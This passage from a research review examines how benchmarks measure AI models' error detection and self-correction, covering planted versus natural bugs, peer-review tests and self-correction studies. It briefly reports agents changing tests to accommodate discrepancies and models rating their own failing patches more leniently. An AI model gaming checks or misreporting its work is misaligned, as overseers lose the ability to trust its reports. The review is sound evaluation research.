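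Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy modules, but gave the real reason for only 41%. When stronger models flagged a buggy module, they almost always gave the real reason. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 both flagged the module with the immediate reset but objected to a piece of legal syntax and did not mention the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have changed a harmless line and left the bug in place. The check covered only the main set, so it is unclear whether models explain mutants more accurately than natural bugs.

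### When the planted bugs are harder

An older experiment at OpenAI shows that planted bugs can also be harder to find than real ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. The contractors could run a critic model on their work and were told to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

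The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem, so someone had already noticed each bug. Other contractors who reviewed the code fully described the problems more often for the natural bugs than for the planted ones. The planted bugs were also more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues warn that the planted bugs were "quite different" from the errors models make naturally.

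Such filters can have a large effect. Suppose a pool contains 100 easy bugs, each with a 90% chance of being caught by a reviewer, and 100 hard bugs, each with a 10% chance. The reviewer would catch 50% of the pool. If researchers keep only bugs that the reviewer misses at least once in three attempts, about 27 easy bugs and nearly all the hard ones remain, and the expected detection rate drops to 27%. If they instead keep only bugs from the same pool that the reviewer caught in one earlier attempt, 90 easy bugs and 10 hard ones remain, and the rate rises to 82%. In practice, one filter used a model and the other a person. The model and the person may find different bugs hard, so the real effect was probably smaller.

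The direction of the bias therefore depends on how researchers collected the planted and natural bugs. In the hardware benchmark, a program planted small changes without trying to hide them, and the natural bugs were ones that made a test fail, whether or not anyone had noticed them. OpenAI hid its planted bugs from a critic and took its natural bugs from those that people had already found.

The OpenAI paper also describes natural bugs that were hard to catch. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt difficult competition problems until they had both working and failing solutions, then asked contractors to pick the one that worked. Comments from an early critic model did not significantly help, and the researchers report that critics could not spot the bugs. In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". In 24% of the cases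 where it raised a problem, contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the quality of the answer. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The critic therefore found natural errors that people had overlooked, but the test did not measure what share of such errors it found.

Planted bugs also helped training more here than planted errors did in the multiplication and Sudoku experiments. By an automated measure, critics trained without them did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check the critiques against, and that this weakened the training signal.

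### How hard should a planted error be?

Researchers also plant errors in scientific papers to test models as peer reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) uses ten psychology papers with ten errors in each. The first set of errors was too basic, and the models caught so many that the test could not distinguish one model from another. Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, many of them made by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

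On the final set, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, such as not stating whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain.

The 71% figure is weak evidence of how many natural errors GPT-5.5 would catch, because Litvak adjusted the difficulty until the test was informative. The same model would presumably have scored much higher on the discarded set. Litvak also chose errors evenly across categories, without knowing how common each category is in published psychology. The answer key may contain mistakes, since Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not verify all 100 by hand. The test also did not measure false alarms, although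 GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested planted errors at three levels of severity, labelled subtle, clear and blatant. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to plant errors in 15 astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro to plant them in 15 machine-learning papers, for a total of 357 errors. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a result in the abstract, and a blatant one might turn 14 galaxies into 140. The table gives average detection rates for the reviewing systems that caught more than a handful of errors.

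| Field and type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Astrophysics, numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Astrophysics, mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| Astrophysics, general | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine learning, citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Machine learning, numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Machine learning, mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
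| Machine learning, general | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The systems caught blatant errors most often in every row, but detection did not always rise steadily from subtle to clear to blatant errors. Among general errors, they caught more subtle ones than clear ones in both fields. The subtle errors included typos and wrong words, such as "affect" for "effect", while the clear ones included a method that did not match the results and a reference to evidence that did not exist. A typo does little harm to a paper but is easy to see. After correction for the number of tests, the upward trend was significant in astrophysics only for citation errors, and in machine learning for every category except general errors.

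Each planted error was a single edit that left the rest of the paper unchanged. One edit changed the number of galaxies in the abstract from 14 to 140, but the body text still gave 14 and a table still listed 14. A reviewer can catch an error like this by comparing two passages, without knowing any astrophysics. A natural mistake made early in a project may carry through the abstract, tables and conclusions, as the wrong formula did in Schwartz's physics paper, so that comparing passages doesn't reveal it.

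Zubeldia and colleagues used three models to decide whether each review had caught each planted error. One of the researchers judged the reviews of a single paper without first seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had credited a catch that the researcher rejected. The correlations between the three models' verdicts were 0.90 or higher. When the models instead judged whether a general complaint about an unaltered paper was justified, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Scoring is much more consistent when the error is known. This is a large part of the appeal of planting errors, but it also makes results for planted errors hard to compare with results for natural ones.

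### Contradictions and withdrawn papers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from artificial intelligence conferences. GPT-4.1 rewrote one paragraph at a time to contradict a point the paper had made. People who judged 50 of the contradictions found that 34% did not flow from the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The audit gives no comparable figures for the original paragraphs, some of which may also have read badly.

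A planted error can read smoothly and still be one that no author would make. One paper proposed using part of an image-recognition model to defend that model against attacks, and the sentence planted in it called the same part "insufficient" for the purpose. The team's own reviewing system, MLR, caught 73% of the contradictions that targeted a paper's main claim, but only 27% of those three steps removed from it. A paper usually repeats its main claim in several places, and each repetition gives a reviewer another chance to notice the conflict.

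Teo and colleagues also ran MLR and three older systems on 211 finished papers with real errors. The papers' authors had withdrawn them from a public archive and left a comment on what was wrong. A model judged whether each review raised exactly the problem in the comment or, under a looser rule, a similar one. MLR's figures for planted errors depend on whether it wrote one review or combined four.

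| System | All planted errors | Planted errors in a main claim | Withdrawn papers, exact | Withdrawn papers, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, one review | 28.3% | 60.8% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| MLR, four reviews | 41.0% | 73.4% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 14.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 14.8% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

Only some comparisons of the researchers' figures support their conclusion that every system did worse on genuine errors. AI Reviewer caught a larger share of the genuine errors than of all the planted ones under either rule, and AgentReview did so under the looser rule. The conclusion holds for all four systems when genuine errors are compared with planted errors in a main claim under the exact rule. There is a case for that comparison, since an error that leads authors to withdraw a paper has probably damaged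 its main claim.

However, the exact rule may be too strict. One author's comment blamed a flaw in Lemma 9, a supporting step in a proof. MLR's review said the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincingly established, but the judge did not count this as a match. Under the looser rule, though, a review can get credit for general doubt about a proof without finding the flaw.

The two sets of papers also differ in field and length. Half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and only 31 were in computer science, while all of the papers with planted errors came from artificial intelligence conferences. Under the looser rule, MLR caught 36% of the errors in the withdrawn computer science papers and 25% in the mathematics papers. It caught 32% in papers of up to ten pages and 14% in those of more than 20. Differences between the papers could therefore explain some of the gap in detection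 rates between planted and genuine errors.

The withdrawn papers were also selected in much the same way as OpenAI's natural bugs. Someone had to notice each error, and the authors had to consider it serious enough to withdraw the paper. So the set contains no errors that everyone overlooked, and few smaller errors that authors would correct in a new version.

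## Whether the error appears to be the model's own

In the tests on code and papers, models reviewed finished work from other sources. In ordinary use, a model often has to catch an error in its own text, sometimes one sentence after writing it. To test whether this matters, researchers put the same false sentence in the user's turn in one version of a conversation and in the model's turn in another. Any difference in the results must then come from whose turn contains the error.

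### The same error in two turns

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench uses this design. Its latest version tests 14 open models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers. The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "C" for the letter that comes after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems. A language model put one mistake into each worked solution and followed it to a wrong answer.
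- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with more realistic errors.

When the error is in the user's turn, the model writes a reply to it. When the error is in the model's turn, the model continues from that point as if it had written the error itself. Tsui counts how often the model then reaches the right answer, and calculates a "blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

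A blind spot of zero means that the error's placement made no difference, and 100% means that the model recovered from none of the errors in its own turn. The average over the 14 models and three datasets was 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracies behind that figure and the effect of adding "Wait" after an error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
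|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models had the knowledge to fix many of the errors that they left uncorrected in their own turn. How often they recovered from these errors varied widely by model. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Mistral Small recovered from 4.2%.

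Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97% on GSM8K-SC, where its accuracy was 65.2% with the error in the user's turn and 1.9% with the error in its own. Its blind spot was almost as large on the harder problems of PRM800K-SC, at 89%, but the accuracies were 18.1% and 2.0%. The model usually failed on those problems whichever turn contained the error.

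Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% while the error stayed in the model's turn, so the models could recover without the error being moved to a user's message. One possible reason is that a model continuing its own text tends to carry on towards a conclusion, while replying to a user gives it a fresh start. Moving the error changes both who appears to have written it and where the model begins writing, and "Wait" may provide some of the same fresh start. It may also make a model doubt correct work, but the test couldn't detect this because every item contained an error.

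### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some had none. Qwen3 14B can run with or without its reasoning mode. When the error was in its own turn, it averaged 11.7% accuracy without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" without turning on reasoning gave 86.8%. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did slightly better on GSM8K-SC when the error was in its own turn (91.6%) than when it was in the user's (88.9%).

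Reasoning models can still fail to recover from some kinds of bad start. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They first showed a model a question with a passage of reasoning and asked whether the passage helped to solve it. Then they put the same passage at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Most models could tell when a passage was empty rambling or dealt with an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis when the problem was algebra. But when the unrelated passage was in their own reasoning, they often continued it, and their accuracy fell sharply.

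By contrast, the models were poor at recognising passages that attempted the right question but reached a wrong answer, even when asked to judge them from outside. They also recovered poorly from these passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy remained well below what the models achieved from scratch.

Yang and colleagues planted whole passages, while many of Tsui's items contain a single mistake, so a model may recover from an isolated mistake but still follow a long, confidently worded line of reasoning. Yang and colleagues' comparison is also less closely matched than Tsui's. The instructions for their judging task named the kind of fault to look for, and the model only had to answer yes or no. In the recovery task, the model had to notice the problem unprompted and then solve the question.

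### What training changes

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a model usually write polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included such corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76%.

Part of that fall came from lower accuracy on errors in the user's turn, which makes the ratio look better. On GSM8K-SC, that accuracy dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%, but accuracy on errors in the model's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement was real. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correction rather than more arithmetic. The experiment shows that training can remove much of the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such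 examples caused the blind spot, because the training could work even if the cause was something else.

Tsui also looked for the effect of role inside two small models. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and Tsui found a direction in these numbers that distinguished errors in the user's turn from errors in the model's turn. Tsui then shifted the numbers towards the user side while leaving the text unchanged. At one strength, the shift raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. So the model's internal representation of the role influences correction, although the shift closed well under half of the gap. "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in this direction, so it probably works in a different way.

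### The models' own errors

The errors in those experiments only appeared to be the model's own. Tsui also tested errors that models had actually made, using wrong answers to existing benchmarks from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was shown its own wrong answers as text from a user. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark.

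The correction rate in the model's turn can't be compared with the rate in the user's turn, because it is zero as a result of how the errors were collected. The collection includes only finished answers that were wrong, so any error the model caught while writing was left out. The blind-spot formula would give 100% for these errors even if the model had corrected only one of them in the user's turn. Tsui therefore treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of their own errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of these corrections may have come from solving the problem again, since the score depends on the final answer.

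With errors placed in the user's turn, Qwen2.5 7B reached the right answer far more often when the errors were planted than when they were its own. It did so in 89.5% of cases with planted errors on GSM8K-SC and 57.6% on PRM800K-SC, but in only 6.4% of cases with its own errors on a set of mathematics problems. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised that last figure to 12.5%. Moving an error to the user's turn helps little if the model cannot solve the problem, and the model's own errors are those it left uncorrected in its first attempt.

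Tsui therefore calls the size of the blind spot "a property of the controlled design", not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in deployment. Unlike most controlled rates in this field, the 64.5% measures failure, so an unrepresentative test can make models look worse than they are. Many of the planted errors are easy to fix when they appear outside the model's own turn, so accuracy can fall a long way when they are moved into it. If a model can fix only 6% of its own errors when they appear outside its turn, moving them into its turn can lower accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. The model may also fail to correct the other 94%, but not because they are in its own turn.

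### Naming an error and silently avoiding it

Tsui scored final answers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026) instead counts how often a model explicitly identifies a false claim as wrong. The researchers planted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 in an agent's reasoning, then asked the agent to check its work. They compared five conditions with the same claim and the same request:

- The claim appeared only in the agent's reasoning.
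- It appeared again in a user message that began with "Wait,".
- It appeared again in a user message without that word.
- It appeared again as the result of a calculator tool.
- It appeared again in a block labelled as the system's memory.

The study covers 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 cases in each. In ten of them, at least one outside role significantly increased explicit correction, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the false claims in logic puzzles when they appeared only in its reasoning, but 93.3% when a user message repeated them. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 53.3% to 93.3% on arithmetic. In the two combinations without a significant gain, the models already rejected at least two thirds of the claims that appeared only in their reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

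Little of the memory block's effect seems to come from repetition drawing attention to the claim. Repeating the claim inside the agent's reasoning raised Qwen2.5 72B's rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, while putting the second copy in the memory block raised it to 70.0%. The system role alone doesn't explain that result either. With a meaningless label in place of "memory", the rate was 30.0%, lower than the 40.0% for a claim set apart by tags with no role. The word "memory" therefore contributed much of the gain, perhaps because it made the claim look like a record that could be wrong.

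The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. The researchers scored the arithmetic cases both ways for two models:

| Model and place of the claim | Explicitly rejected | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, user message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, calculator result | 43.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
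| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, user message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, calculator result | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

No condition differed significantly from "reasoning only" in final answers. With 30 cases, however, the study could have missed sizeable effects, and Llama's fall from 70.0% to 56.7% is compatible with anything from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7. The conditions can also rank in opposite orders on correct final answers and on open rejection of the claim. Llama was most likely to reach the right answer when the claim came from the calculator and least likely when it came from memory, yet it almost never openly rejected the calculator's claim.

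This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where the error's placement had a large effect on final answers. The likely reason is that the agents in the newer study were asked to check their work in every condition, while Tsui's models just continued writing. A new message asking a model to check its work may be enough to make it solve the problem again. Whether the model also tells the user about the original mistake depends more on where that mistake appears.

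The better measure depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants only the answer to an arithmetic problem loses little if the model silently avoids a mistake. An engineer whose other programs have already used a false intermediate result needs the model to report the error.

The gains do not measure how often such failures occur in practice, because the researchers kept only cases in which a model had failed to reject the planted claim before being asked to check. They also knew which claim was false and repeated that one, whereas a developer would first have to find it. They did not repeat correct claims to see how often the models wrongly rejected those. They think wrong rejections are unlikely because the models rarely adopted false claims from outside roles, but a model that generally distrusts outside claims would also rarely adopt false ones.

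### Ratings of a model's own work

Models often check for errors by rating work, as when a coding agent decides whether its patch is ready. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. A model rated its patch either in the conversation where it had written it or in a new conversation, where the patch appeared as a user's text. The project's software tests showed which patches worked.

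When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a working patch above a failing one. This chance fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for patches that failed the tests.

The effect was much weaker for other models' work. Claude Sonnet 4 still separated GPT-5's patches with 99% success when they appeared in Claude's own previous turn. Across pairings of models, the bias was strongest when a model rated its own work. Self-Correction Bench and *The Self-Correction Illusion* mainly put errors from elsewhere into a model's turn. A model may be more lenient towards text it actually wrote, so these tests may understate the effect of role.

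A similar tendency to keep earlier answers appears in a simpler task. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. These figures include changes from right to wrong, so they don't measure how well Gemma caught errors.

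Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the display was accurate. It was therefore checking the answer against the question, not just copying what it saw, though it still kept the obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

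### When only the label changes

A test can also state explicitly who produced the work. For *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models choose 20 ingredients for a story from a shared list of 200. The same models then rated the selections, which contained no prose whose style could reveal the author. For each model, the researchers paired one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had rated about equally without labels. They then showed the model each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

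The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually made the selection. The true author made no significant difference to the rating. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Six of them rated work higher when it was labelled as their own, and lower when it was labelled as another model's, than when it had no label.

In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised ratings for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility. Neither task had a verifiable right answer, so a higher rating for a story idea or proposal does not show that a model missed an error. Chae and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to work that is objectively right or wrong.

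Khullar and colleagues describe the effect of stated authorship as weak. When they told models who had written a patch, average security ratings under different labels usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. This is compatible with the 0.43-point effect, which is only about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale. Telling a model who wrote the work has a small effect that is detectable in a large study, but leaving the work in the model's own turn can have a much larger one.

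### Reviewing and noticing

A test that presents a model's errors as someone else's text measures how well the model reviews text. For example, the detection rates from the hardware benchmark are useful evidence for a developer who pastes a finished module into a new conversation and asks for a review. But they may overstate how many of the same bugs a model would notice while writing the module, when the faulty line is part of its own unfinished work and nobody has asked it to look for errors.

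How much a controlled test is likely to overstate error-catching depends on the model and the error. The overstatement could be large for a simple slip and a model without reasoning training, because such models fix many slips in outside text that they leave uncorrected in their own turn. For a reasoning model, where the same slip appears may make little difference. If the model has misunderstood the problem, it may miss the error in either place, as Qwen2.5 did with most of its own wrong answers.

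## What the test tells the model

A request for a review helps a model because it suggests there may be an error to find. Test prompts often help further by revealing that an answer is wrong, isolating the faulty step, naming the kind of error to look for, or leaving only a few lines to search. A test of self-correction may also begin with a first attempt so poor that it is easy to improve. Some early claims that models could correct themselves depended on these advantages, as researchers found when they repeated the experiments without them.

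### Feedback from the answer key

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction look promising. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, then repeats the cycle. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. Both groups reported clear improvements.

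Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) re-examined these claims. Reflexion's question-answering experiment and a similar method called RCI had checked each answer against the answer key. The process stopped if the answer was right, and the model tried again if it was wrong. The prompt never contained the right answer, but every request for another attempt meant that the last answer was wrong. The model therefore didn't have to detect its errors, and it couldn't spoil a right answer by revising it.

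Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts, which the models had to recall). The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | With answer key | Without key, one revision | Without key, two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
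| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Guessing could produce much of the gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. After a wrong answer, a random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that is also wrong, a guess among the last three is right a third of the time. Two random guesses would therefore correct half of the wrong answers, raising GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than this, and GPT-4 scored lower.

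Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept most of its answers on GSM8K, and the changes it made more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. The prompt may have contributed, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three other prompts on two more models, and none raised either model's accuracy. With the mildest prompt, which was to verify whether the answer was correct, GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, but Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two revisions. GPT-4 and the two extra models answered at most 200 questions from each set, so the smallest declines could be due to chance, but none of these results suggests an improvement.

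This criticism applies to only part of the work on Reflexion. In its programming and game experiments, the feedback came from running the code or playing the game, which is also possible in ordinary use. But an agent that must write its own tests may get unreliable feedback from them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 agent runs that ended in a faulty engineering simulation. In 55% of these runs, the agent both tested too few cases and used checks too general to verify the numbers. In 12%, it changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy.

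### A weak first attempt

A test can also help the model by leaving part of the task out of the first prompt and revealing it only when the model has to revise. In one Self-Refine experiment, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing.

Most of the apparent self-correction in one Self-Refine experiment came from a better instruction. In the published results, revision raised the share of the given concepts that the model used from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer version of GPT-3.5 and saw a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts, the first attempt used 81.8% of them, and the same revision procedure lowered the figure to 75.1%.

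Extra attempts can give a similar false impression. In a method called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine independent answers did better, at 88.2%.

### What a fair test requires

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed this research and found that papers often failed to specify which claim they were testing. They separated three questions, each with its own requirements:

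- Can a model improve its best first answer by itself? The same model must write and revise the answer with the same information, starting from a strong first prompt.
- Can it improve its best first answer with outside help? If the model can search the web while checking, for example, it must also be able to search while writing the first answer.
- Does self-correction give better results than other methods? The comparison must include strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computing, such as a vote among several answers.

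None of these tests may use the answer key. The survey also requires that researchers who conclude that self-correction fails have used strong prompts for the correction step.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which models successfully corrected themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks with answers that are easy to check. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately.

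The survey's requirements mainly concern whether the final answer improves. It recommends measuring error detection directly but does not require it, so a study could meet every requirement without showing how many errors the model noticed. A strong first prompt also prevents many easy errors, so the errors in a fair test of self-correction tend to be harder than those in an unfair one.

### The place of the error

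*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tests finding errors and fixing them separately. Google's PaLM 2 attempted five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or working out where objects end up after a series of swaps. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four kinds, and a program marked it in the fifth. The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, but GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake, or recognised that there was none, in only 52.9% of the solutions.

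To test whether PaLM 2 could fix mistakes, the researchers deleted the marked step and everything after it. The model then had up to eight tries to write a different step before finishing the solution. The researchers helped only by removing the faulty text and discarding new steps that repeated it. The prompt did not mention a mistake. As a control, the researchers also restarted solutions at a random step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

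| Puzzle | Average number of steps | Restart at the marked step | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets in order | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Telling the model where the error was clearly helped, but restarting from a random step produced about half the gain in four of the five puzzles, partly because that step was sometimes the right one. Even with the true location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every puzzle. The claim in the paper's title that models fail to find errors is therefore more convincing than the claim that they can correct them.

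*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution even when the prompt included a correct solution.

### A set in which 85% of the answers are wrong

Tyen and colleagues chose solutions so that 85% of them had a wrong final answer, because they wanted their annotators to find as many mistakes as possible. They then tested whether a model's verdict on a solution (mistake or no mistake) could predict whether the final answer was wrong. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that belong to a category, with recall, the share of the category that the model flags:

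F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program calls every answer wrong without examining the solution. For the category "wrong", its precision is 85% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 score of about 92. For the category "right", its F1 score is zero. Weighting the two scores by the size of the categories gives 0.85 × 92 + 0.15 × 0, or 78. Only about a third of the 60 combinations of model, puzzle and prompt scored higher than this program.

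The prompt did not include the 85% figure, so the models had no direct way to know it. But it raised the scores of any model or prompt that tended to call answers wrong. In ordinary work, where more of the answers may be right, the same tendency would produce many more false alarms.

### A short text to search

In the same study, GPT-4 found errors in longer solutions more accurately when it had less to search. The researchers either gave the model a whole solution and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or asked about one step at a time, showing only the solution up to that point. On the bracket puzzles, which had 24.5 steps on average, asking step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 17.1% to 44.3%. On the arithmetic puzzles, which had five steps, accuracy was 44.0% for the whole solution and 42.7% step by step. The puzzles also differ in other ways, but a narrower search would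 naturally help more in a longer text.

Part of the rise probably came from models reporting errors more readily. A model that answers 24 questions about a solution has 24 chances to report an error. Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell considerably as they moved from one question per solution to a written analysis of every step. Few solutions were free of mistakes, so this drop had little effect on the overall score.

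### An instruction to look for errors

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest matched comparison of prompted and unprompted error detection. Its test, PCBench, has 1,200 mathematics problems, each with a planted flaw. Some problems contain two contradictory conditions, and others require the model to continue a solution that contains a mistake. Fifteen models received each problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check for errors. A model scored only if its response pointed out the flaw.

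| Model | Flaws reported without the instruction | Flaws reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |

Across all fifteen models, the average rose from about 26% to 66%. The problems and models were the same in both conditions, so this is a large effect for a single instruction. It is harder to judge how much of the effect is useful, because Li and colleagues did not test how often the instruction leads models to report flaws in sound problems.

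The instruction may also change what a model reports more than what it notices. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but a later sentence gives the amount as 182 yards, which is half. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly returned to this contradiction in its reasoning, then chose 182 yards and answered without mentioning the conflict. On the easiest problems, its responses averaged 956 tokens when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was flawed. With the instruction, they averaged 1,014. The extra length without the instruction suggests that the flaws often disrupted the model's reasoning even when it did not report them.

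*Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on short questions that contain an error, with no request to check for one. One question, for example, gives a Spanish district three municipalities when it has four. The dataset has about 14,700 such questions, averaging 27 tokens, or about 20 words, so a model has very little text to search. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and correct questions, 13 models averaged an F1 score of 47.0 for detection. Claude 3.5 scored highest, at 64.0.

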